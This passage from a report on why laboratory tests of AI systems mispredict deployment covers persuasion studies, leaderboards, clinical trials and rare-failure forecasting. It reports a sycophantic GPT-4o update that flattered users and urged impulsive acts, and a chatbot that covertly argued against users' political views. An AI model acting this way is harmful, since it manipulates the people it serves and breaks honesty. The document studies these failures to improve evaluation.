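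Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) had much more success in *InterviewPlayground*. They used simulated participants to test five AI systems that interview people for research, on topics such as weight management and the use of AI at work. Each participant had invented memories and traits, such as how much they talked and how willing they were to reveal sensitive information. They then ran the same interviews with 450 people. Across 12 measures, the average correlation between the simulated and human results was 0.86.

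The result was probably better partly because an interviewer leads the conversation. Many of the measures describe what the interviewer does, such as how many leading questions it asks, and this may not change much with who is answering. In Bean's trial, the user had to decide what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to believe. The comparisons also differed. Ivey and colleagues compared averages for different interviewers and topics, while Bean and colleagues tried to predict which cases people would get wrong with a given model. A simulation may show which interviewers are better but fail to predict where a particular patient will go wrong.

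The simulation was weakest at predicting how people felt. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with participants' overall experience and 0.60 with their comfort, and they underestimated both. Simulated participants who were uncomfortable tended to say so, which led the interviewer to change the subject. Real participants more often kept quiet during the interview and reported the problem in other ways, such as in a survey afterwards. A developer relying on the simulation could therefore fail to notice that a system keeps pressing people who are too polite to object.

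Even the high correlations do not show that simulated users can predict deployment, because the simulation predicted the results of another laboratory study. The 450 people were paid and had agreed to an interview on an assigned topic. The researchers had also adjusted the simulated participants' mix of traits to match the human participants' self-reports. A developer testing an unreleased product may not have that information about its future users.

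Ai and colleagues expected a similar limit in 2007, when researchers were already building simulated callers from recorded conversations. They found that students and the public used a broadly similar mix of requests, answers and confirmations, so a simulation based on the students might reproduce the general structure of a call. But it would interrupt less often than the public did, and a system tuned on it could be poorly prepared for frequent interruptions.

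## Uptake, duration and scale

Participants in a trial usually use the AI system because the researcher pays them to. After release, people may ignore the system, try it once and give up, or never hear of it. Uptake is how many people use a system outside a study, and how much. If uptake is low, a trial that accurately measures the effect on users can still greatly overstate the effect on the population.

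### From users to a population

Suppose an AI tutor raises the test scores of students who use it by 0.30 standard deviations, but only one in ten students in a school district uses it. If the tutor has no effect on the others, the average score rises by 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 standard deviations. More generally, if *u* is the share of people who use a system,

effect on the population = u × (average effect on users) + (1 − u) × (average effect on non-users).

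The last term may not be zero. If the tutor frees teachers to help the other students and those students gain 0.02 each, the population effect rises to 0.048. If teachers instead spend their time fixing the tutor's technical problems and the other students lose 0.02 each, the effect falls to 0.012.

The calculation also assumes that students who choose the tutor gain as much as those a researcher told to use it. They may gain more if they choose it because it suits them. If they gain 0.60, the population effect doubles to 0.06. But the keenest users may be students who were already doing well and have little to gain.

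The district could measure the overall effect by offering the tutor to a random half of its students and comparing everyone in the two halves, whether or not they used it. This intention-to-treat estimate is a better forecast of what buying the tutor will achieve, but it requires a much larger trial. A trial needs about 175 students per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.30, and about 17,500 per group for an effect of 0.03. A field trial with a few hundred students could therefore miss the effect even if the laboratory result was correct.

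### Persuasion among paid participants

Studies of political persuasion provide some of the best evidence on uptake, because researchers have measured both how persuasive AI is and how many people will talk to it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasiveness in about 19,000 text conversations between 6,923 participants and either an AI model or a human. Participants did not know which they were talking to. In most conversations, the persuader argued for one of ten UK policies, and participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and afterwards.

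AI moved participants' views by about 14 points compared with a non-political chat. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved them by 8.3 points, or 9.7 after coaching that included practice against the AI.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human typing speed. Without the limit, its messages averaged 294 words, and the debaters' averaged 54. Paid participants may read 294 words about rail policy, but someone who gets the same message from a campaign on their phone may not. The advantage may therefore be smaller where people expect short messages.

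The researchers also tested whether AI could raise real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than a control group, compared with 6.6 pence more for those who talked to the canvassers. Donations are better evidence than changes in stated opinion, particularly since *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior were uncorrelated. But participants were giving away a small bonus they had just received from the researchers, and might be less generous with their own money.

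Low uptake could not reduce any of these effects, because participants earned about £12 an hour and could not end a conversation before the second exchange. The researchers also excluded people who dropped out before the conversation or failed a check that they were engaging with it. This suits a study of how persuasive AI is to people who listen, but a charity needs to know how much it will raise per person it approaches. Claude raised 3.2 times as much per conversation as the canvassers, so canvassers would still raise more per person approached if they got people to talk more than 3.2 times as often as Claude did. But an AI system can approach many more people for the same cost.

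### Getting people to talk

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) split persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. In their survey experiments, which ensured that participants received the message, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign ads. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on about 19,000 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign ads.

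To test the first step, Chen and colleagues ran ads on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. The ads reached 8,253 users and produced 73 conversations in which the user made at least two statements, a rate of 0.9 percent. The researchers assumed that each conversation would have a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, as in one of their survey experiments. The average effect on everyone who saw the ad would be only 0.04 points. They estimate that showing the same ad to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

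They also estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video ads. But this comparison depends on how much weaker each method becomes outside a survey. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an ad's effect in a survey would remain if people saw it on YouTube. The median answer was 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. For the cost estimate, they used 1 percent for ads but assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect.

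With the median answer instead, a video ad's survey effect of 5 points shrinks to 0.7 points, so about one viewer in 143 changes their mind. At 5 cents a view, the ad costs about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot would then be roughly seven to ten times as expensive, even if it lost none of its effect outside the survey. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people they recruited through Prolific were more willing to engage with it than people who came through Meta. Recruiting on Prolific was the cheapest method, at $48, but Prolific had only about 110,000 active US users.

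Field evidence on ordinary campaigning also suggests that survey effects shrink a great deal in the field. Chen and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Kalla and Broockman of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact in general elections has minimal persuasive effects. We can't use this result to estimate how much AI's effects would shrink, because the experiments mostly tested human campaigning in elections where voters knew the parties and often had firm preferences. People may change their minds more easily about a policy they have rarely considered.

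### Covert argument in ordinary use

A chatbot that people already use for other purposes does not have to attract their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

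Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert effect depends on how often the policy came up and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. If the policy came up for one person in ten, covert argument moved those people by about 0.34 standard deviations, almost as much as the open conversation. If it came up for everyone, covert argument moved them about a tenth as much. This matters because a developer could build a chatbot that raises the subject itself. The estimate is also imprecise. With three equal groups, the standard error would be about 0.04 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier views.

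Which effect is the better forecast depends on who is trying to persuade people. A campaign without control of a popular chatbot has to get people to talk to its own, so an open conversation is the closer match. But the 21-point effect applies only to people who have that conversation. If 0.9 percent of those who see an ad have it, as in the test on Meta, the average effect on everyone who sees the ad is about 0.2 points.

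A developer that controls a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, so the covert effect is the better guide to its influence. A one-point effect across all those users would be about five times the average effect of the campaign's ad, and if the chatbot had 100 million users, it would change the views of a million people. Covert argument could therefore change more minds in total, even though it is much less persuasive per person. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. That is a good argument about campaigns, but it is less reassuring about developers, who could persuade users covertly.

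Most chatbots are not ordinarily used to change people's minds about policy. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models persuaded people when instructed to argue for a side, but had no significant effect when they only provided information. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other studies in which ordinary conversations with chatbots did shift people's political views, so it remains unclear whether ordinary use has this effect.

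The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults around the time of Britain's 2024 general election. Among chatbot users, 32 percent said they had used one for political information, equivalent to 13 percent of eligible voters. If only those voters could be influenced, a 10-point effect on each of them would be a 1.3-point effect on the electorate. Chatbot use has grown since then, so 13 percent is probably too low for a forecast today.

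### AI in the 2026 midterms

US campaigns tried AI persuasion on real voters in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of them used chatbots to text voters, and that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign got replies from only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is much longer than the 14 minutes of a typical policy conversation in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, but it may include long gaps between texts.

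Tadepalli argues that the persuasion seen in studies has not carried over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, with Republicans accounting for about 90 percent, but polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If the ads had changed many minds, Tadepalli would have expected Republicans to do better than the polls predicted.

This is weak evidence about AI conversations. Most of the money went to ads rather than chatbots, and many other things could have moved voters or made the polls wrong. If 1.7 percent of the voters the campaign texted replied, and each of them moved by 21 points, the average effect across everyone texted would be less than 0.4 points. That is far smaller than the error in the polls, so the lack of a visible swing is compatible with large effects on the few people who talk to a chatbot.

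Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. On this view, a more persuasive model would make little difference to a campaign unless more people were willing to talk to it. That is plausible for unsolicited texts but may not hold for assistants that people consult every day.

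### How long the effects last

Most persuasion studies measure people's views immediately after a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also included a follow-up a month later, and Chen and colleagues followed up after five weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again after five to ten months.

| Study | Persuader | Time since conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
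|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Five weeks | About 38% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Several AI models | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Humans | 5–10 months | 5% |

In the last study, AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so AI's lead shrank from more than 5 points to 1.5. The rate of decline also depends on the measure. The 38 percent for Chen and colleagues comes from a single question about tuition fees for immigrants. On a scale that combined three questions, 57 percent of the effect remained.

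An early follow-up can't show how fast an effect will fade in later months. If 40 percent of an effect survived each month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. The later survey suggests that views instead change back quickly at first and then more slowly, though the studies used different models and issues.

Whether this matters depends on the outcome. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 to keep or donate, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The charity would still have the money from the first donation, but it could not count on another. A campaign needs a change of mind to last only until people vote, so a conversation the day before an election might matter much more than an equally persuasive one months earlier.

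Studies of a single conversation could also understate the effect of regular use. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points, and 40 percent of the total effect survives until the next one. The effect immediately after a conversation would then build up to about 17 points:

10 / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 16.7.

This assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is unlikely if the user has heard the arguments before. But Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them. The eight-week experiment found no large cumulative effect, perhaps because the policy seldom came up. There is not yet enough evidence to say whether months of open discussion with a chatbot would have more or less effect than a single conversation suggests.

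### From a task to a whole company

Low uptake can also make large effects at work hard to see in a company's results. In the early experiment, programmers with an AI assistant wrote a web server 56 percent faster. The researchers chose a task that AI could help with and measured only that task. Such tasks may be a small part of the work at a company.

Suppose an AI system halves the time it takes to write a piece of code. At a hypothetical company, programmers spend 30 percent of their time writing code, half of them use AI, and those who do use it for two-thirds of their code.

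| What we measure | Time saved |
|---|---|
| One coding task done with AI | 50% |
| All the code written by a programmer who uses AI | 33% |
| That programmer's whole working week | 10% |
| The working time of all programmers | 5% |
| The working time of all staff, a tenth of whom are programmers | 0.5% |

All five figures are correct, but a manager who saw only the first might expect the company to need far fewer people, and one who saw only the last might conclude that the system barely works.

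Saving time also does not necessarily increase output. If senior staff must review all new code and are already busy, faster programming will only lengthen the review queue. Even if AI wrote code instantly, a programmer who spends 70 percent of the week on other work could produce at most 1/0.70 = 1.43 times as much, unless AI also sped up the other work. These limits may be one reason technical workers in METR's survey reported larger gains in speed than in the value of their work.

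The company's gain could grow even if the model didn't improve. If every programmer used AI for all their code, the saving across the whole staff would triple to 1.5 percent. It would grow further if other departments found uses for AI or programmers built tools that saved their colleagues time. Forecasting next year's gain therefore requires predicting how people will use the system as well as how much it will help them.

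### When everyone has the system

An effect can also disappear when everyone uses the system. Suppose employers interview 10 of every 100 applicants, and a trial finds that an AI system for writing cover letters raises an applicant's chance of an interview from 10 to 15 percent. If every applicant uses the system and employers still interview only 10 of every 100, the average chance will be 10 percent.

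A trial could be even more misleading at an intermediate stage. If half the applicants use the system and it still makes them one and a half times as likely to get an interview, users have a 12 percent chance and non-users an 8 percent chance. Comparing the two groups suggests a benefit of 4 percentage points, but the average applicant is no better off than before, because users have gained 2 points at the expense of non-users. Random assignment does not solve this, because applicants who have the system affect the chances of those who don't.

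Political campaigns compete in a similar way. If two rival campaigns reach the same voters with equally persuasive chatbots, their effects may largely cancel out, even if each chatbot would have changed many minds on its own. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI developers could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

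## Ratings and outcomes

A study with the right participants, realistic tasks and a good estimate of uptake can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Researchers often use a proxy outcome, such as an expert's rating of a treatment plan, because the outcome that matters is slow, rare or expensive to measure. Such poor construct validity can spoil a field trial as easily as a laboratory study.

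### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy is a sound basis for judging a system if the system's effect on the proxy corresponds to its effect on the outcome. A trial estimates the system's average effect on the proxy P, which is the average of P(1) − P(0), while the developer wants to know its average effect on the outcome Y, which is the average of Y(1) − Y(0). The two effects need not be on the same scale, but systems that raise the proxy more should also raise the outcome more, and a system that has no effect on the outcome should have no effect on the proxy.

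Even when a proxy correlates with an outcome, improving the proxy may not improve the outcome. Suppose half the doctors at a clinic are careful. Each of them scores 8 out of 10 for written notes, and 95 percent of their patients recover. The other doctors are rushed. Each of them scores 4, and 85 percent of their patients recover. Note scores and recovery rates are perfectly correlated, with 2.5 more recoveries per 100 patients for each extra point. The clinic then buys an AI system that expands brief notes into thorough ones, so the rushed doctors score 8 too. The average score rises from 6 to 8, and based on the correlation, the clinic would expect 5 more recoveries per 100 patients. But the rushed doctors examine people no more carefully than before, so no additional patients recover.

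The risk is greater if a developer trains a system to do well on the proxy, because training favors anything that raises the score, whether or not it helps anyone. Researchers call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

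OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good before the release. A small number of users also seemed to like the model in A/B tests, which tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company sided with the users and later called this "the wrong call."

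An A/B test on live users avoids most of the selection and scrutiny effects of a laboratory study. OpenAI's users had not volunteered for an experiment, and they were asking about their own problems. OpenAI still drew the wrong conclusion from its test, because people can like a reply that is bad for them. With more users, OpenAI would have measured approval more precisely, but still not whether the replies were good for people.

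The test was not independent of the training either. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals used in training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. A model trained to earn approval will probably do well in a test that counts approval, even if its replies have become worse.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But the problem was clear within two days of the full release, so the short length of the A/B test was probably not the main reason OpenAI missed it.

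OpenAI's expert testers were right this time, but to know how much weight their unease deserved, we would also need to know how often they felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble. OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy and would block launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early phase in which interested users could try a model and comment on it. Their comments may reveal more than a thumbs-up does, but selection effects return because users choose whether to take part.

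### AI advice in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the medical record as the clinician fills it in. A green signal means no concerns, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one interrupts the clinician.

In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the records of a random sample of visits. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. When called about a week after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI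 group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39 percent of patients answered the call.

The physicians judged only the written record. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in the notes rather than the care, as in the invented clinic. History-taking errors fell the most, by 32 percent, and a clinician who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer could seem to have made such an error. However, the physicians also found fewer wrong prescriptions, which longer notes don't easily explain.

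The raters often disagreed with each other about whether a record contained an error. This probably did not create the difference between the groups, because random disagreement tends to hide differences. Automated ratings are more suspect. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22 percent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13 percent in the human ratings. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenAI, acknowledge that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, since the clinicians had also received advice from an AI model.

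Patients' later behavior can also be a misleading proxy. Those who received medication that the raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 percent) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3 percent). Some patients may have gone elsewhere because they were not given a drug they wanted. A clinic that judged its staff by how many patients went elsewhere could end up rewarding unnecessary prescriptions.

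### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later trial designed mainly to measure patients' health, which ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

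Experts again preferred the records of clinicians with the tool, with 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for diagnoses and 1.71 times for treatment plans. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent). The raw odds ratio was 1.08, slightly against the tool. Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians changed it to 0.77, in the tool's favor, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08.

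The two figures can differ in direction because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
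| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI system cut failures by a quarter at each clinic, but it looked harmful in the combined figures because most of its patients were at the clinic where failures were common. The adjusted figure in the Penda trial corrects for such imbalances, so it is the better estimate. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favored the tool, but they are weaker support than independent estimates would be because the statistical model pulls each one toward the overall average.

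The adjusted result is still compatible with anything from a 45 percent reduction in the odds of failure to an 8 percent increase. Agweyu and colleagues estimated an average of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They had designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2 percent to 1 percent, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. If failures fell by 13 percent, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, a trial would need about 128,000 patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, with the same allowance for clustering that the trial's planners made.

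The trial therefore does not show whether the experts' ratings were a good proxy. It also does not rule out a useful benefit. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, so if it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one would cost about $8, excluding the cost of building and supporting the tool.

Care may not have improved as much as the ratings did. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the experts may partly have been rating the model's writing. Patients with a fever were no more likely to receive correct antibiotic treatment in the AI group (42 percent, compared with 46 percent), although this comparison covers only 315 people. In the red-alert cases that the experts reviewed, clinicians fully followed the advice only about 20 percent of the time, even though the experts considered 92 percent of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

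Management may matter too. In the earlier study, treatment errors fell by only 4 percent in the first month, before Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The randomized trial added no incentives to use the tool. Its result may be a good forecast for a clinic that only switches the tool on, but may underestimate the benefit for one that works hard to get its staff to use it.

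### What a vote measures

Votes on a public leaderboard are a much cheaper proxy. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site converts the votes into Bradley–Terry scores. Even if the voters were representative of a model's eventual users, a vote would show only which reply someone preferred after reading both, usually before knowing whether the advice would work.

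People's choices also depend on what they think they are judging. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 200 participants compared models' usual replies with replies from versions retrained to act less like an oracle. Participants asked only which reply they preferred chose the retrained version 46 percent of the time. Those asked to judge with self-discovery in mind chose it 53 percent of the time, a small difference but enough to make it the more frequent choice.

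People may also prefer a system that does not measurably improve the result. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), participants allocating money to charities clearly preferred having an AI facilitator, but the facilitator did not significantly increase agreement within their groups.

Style can outweigh accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Chatbot Arena's own researchers, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated the effect of style by adding it to the equation that produces the scores. For length alone, the equation is

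log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

If models A and B are equally strong, the length coefficient γ is 1, and A writes 600 words to B's 200, A will win about 62 percent of the votes. Length affected votes much more than headings, lists or bold type did. After the researchers controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

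The site's operator, now called Arena, later found that very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking when Arena controlled for tone and emojis. Voters thus seem to reward some of the same qualities that misled OpenAI.

Both analyses are observational, and a long answer may be long because it contains a useful explanation, so controlling for length can remove some of the quality along with the style. If a developer wants to predict which model people will choose, the unadjusted ranking may be better, because ordinary users may like long, cheerful answers too. The adjusted ranking may be better for predicting which model gives correct answers, but votes are a poor measure of correctness.

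### The Leaderboard Illusion

A developer that knows what voters like can also select for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the leaderboard.

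Choosing the highest score exaggerates a model's strength even if all the versions are identical, because some will score higher by chance. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The margin of error was about 21 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high. The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they do not know how much Meta gained.

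Arena replied that the two copies' scores were within the expected margin of error. It added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. It estimated that the best of 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. These figures are compatible with the 21 points, because chance affects scores less as votes accumulate. Arena is also right to dismiss a simulation in which ten versions gained about 100 points, since that result depends on how much the researchers assumed the scores would vary.

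But new votes correct only for luck. If a company picks the version with the most appealing tone, that version will keep its advantage however many people vote. Arena welcomes private testing as a way for companies to find their best model. The blogger Simon Willison objected, after Arena's first response, that letting companies pick the top score and hide the rest encourages them to game the system. Who is right depends largely on whether the version voters like best is also the most useful.

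The two sides also disagree about training on data from the site. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts from the site, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. Arena objects that an AI judge, not people, decided the ArenaHard results. Singh and colleagues respond that ArenaHard scores correlate 98.6 percent with the site's rankings. However, that correlation is across existing models, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained to do better on ArenaHard will gain as much in human votes. The experiment does show that a model can improve greatly on one measure without improving on another.

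### Rankings and real work

Votes in one setting partly predict votes in another. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected programmers' preferences between code suggestions while they worked in their own editors. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general one, but at most 0.1 with most automated coding tests. These figures are imprecise because they cover only about ten models. Both arenas record only preferences, so the correlations between them do not show that the favored models helped programmers get more done.

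A controlled user trial suggests that people's ratings of an AI model may not predict how well they perform with it. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete short coding tasks, either alone or with one of seven models. Models with higher scores on automated tests helped people work faster, although not in proportion to their scores. How often people accepted a model's suggestions or copied its code was related to how helpful they found it, but not to how well they performed. Most participants were students, and the models were far weaker than today's, but METR's first trial also found that experienced developers misjudged whether AI was saving them time.

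A ranking is also weak evidence about how well a model does work that voters rarely test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena scores closely matched results on one question-answering test (a correlation of about 0.97), but that people seldom used the site for long documents or summaries. The site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, when Singh and colleagues studied it. A law firm that wanted a model to summarize long contracts could have learned little from the ranking.

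Some newer leaderboards are more cautious or closer to ordinary use. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's leaderboard, calls its rankings indicative and says they reflect users' preferences rather than performance on specific tasks. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on comparisons people make during their own chats, with corrections for length, formatting and loading time. This setting is more natural, but users still choose a reply before finding out whether it was any good.

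## Estimating deployment behavior before release

A developer can try to correct a laboratory result for the ways deployment will differ, or run further tests to measure those differences. Both approaches rely on assumptions about users or conversations the developer has not yet seen.

### Reweighting a trial

Reweighting corrects for a trial that has too many participants of one kind. The researcher estimates the effect for each kind of user separately, then averages the estimates using the shares expected in deployment:

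forecast = sum over groups of (group's share in deployment × effect on that group in the trial).

Suppose an AI system raises experienced users' scores by 10 points and novices' scores by 2. A trial in which 80 percent of participants are experienced will show an average gain of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. If only 30 percent of users in deployment are experienced, the forecast gain in deployment is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points.

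The corrected figure is less precise, because it depends mostly on the smaller group. In a trial with 110 participants, only 22 would be novices, but their results would get 70 percent of the weight. The corrected figure would be about as precise as an ordinary average from a trial with 43 people.

Reweighting also assumes that participants gain as much as non-participants with the same level of experience. This fails if people joined or stayed away for reasons that nobody recorded. Suppose half of all experienced users would gain 20 points but refuse to take part because they will not work without AI, as some of METR's developers did. Experienced users then gain 15 points on average, and the effect in deployment is 5.9 points. Or suppose the experienced participants are typical, but half of all novices would lose 2 points and stay away because they distrust AI. Novices then gain nothing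 on average, and the effect in deployment is 3 points. The trial would produce the same data in both cases, so reweighting by experience would give 4.4 points each time.

Researchers could ask participants how much they expect to gain from the AI system and reweight by their answers, but they would need the same information about people who declined. They could also randomly vary the payment they offer for joining. Higher pay attracts people who would otherwise stay away, so if the AI system's effect differed between people recruited at low and high pay, that would be a sign of selection. Paying everyone the higher amount once they had agreed to join would keep differences in pay from affecting their work.

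### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are so rare that a test may not find any. If a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent conversations contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a test finds no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, which is roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. At 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 100,000 failures a day.

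The true number could also be zero, since the bound is only the highest rate that the test has not ruled out. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need about 300 million conversations without a failure, which is three days of its total traffic.

Even the bound of 1 in 1,000 assumes that the conversations are a random sample of those in deployment and that graders notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 1 in 500. The conversations must also be independent. If 100 testers each had 30 conversations, and whether the model failed depended entirely on the tester, the effective sample size would be 100 and the bound would be about 3 percent.

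### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Evaluators can estimate how close a model came to failing even when it passes a test. A query might produce a harmful answer once in 50 attempts or once in a billion, and a single harmless answer does not show which. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, estimates how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model will produce a particular harmful text.

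They then use the worst queries in a small test to predict the worst in a much larger set. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, suggests that the score of the worst 1 in *n* queries often rises linearly with log *n*. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger *n*.

In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent of the probability, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ and then to 10⁻².

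| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, asking for instructions. They compared forecasts from small samples with results from much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result from 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve. But across all the sample sizes and models they tried, the average error was about fiftyfold.

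Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any useful answer. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers and searched them for a key term. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

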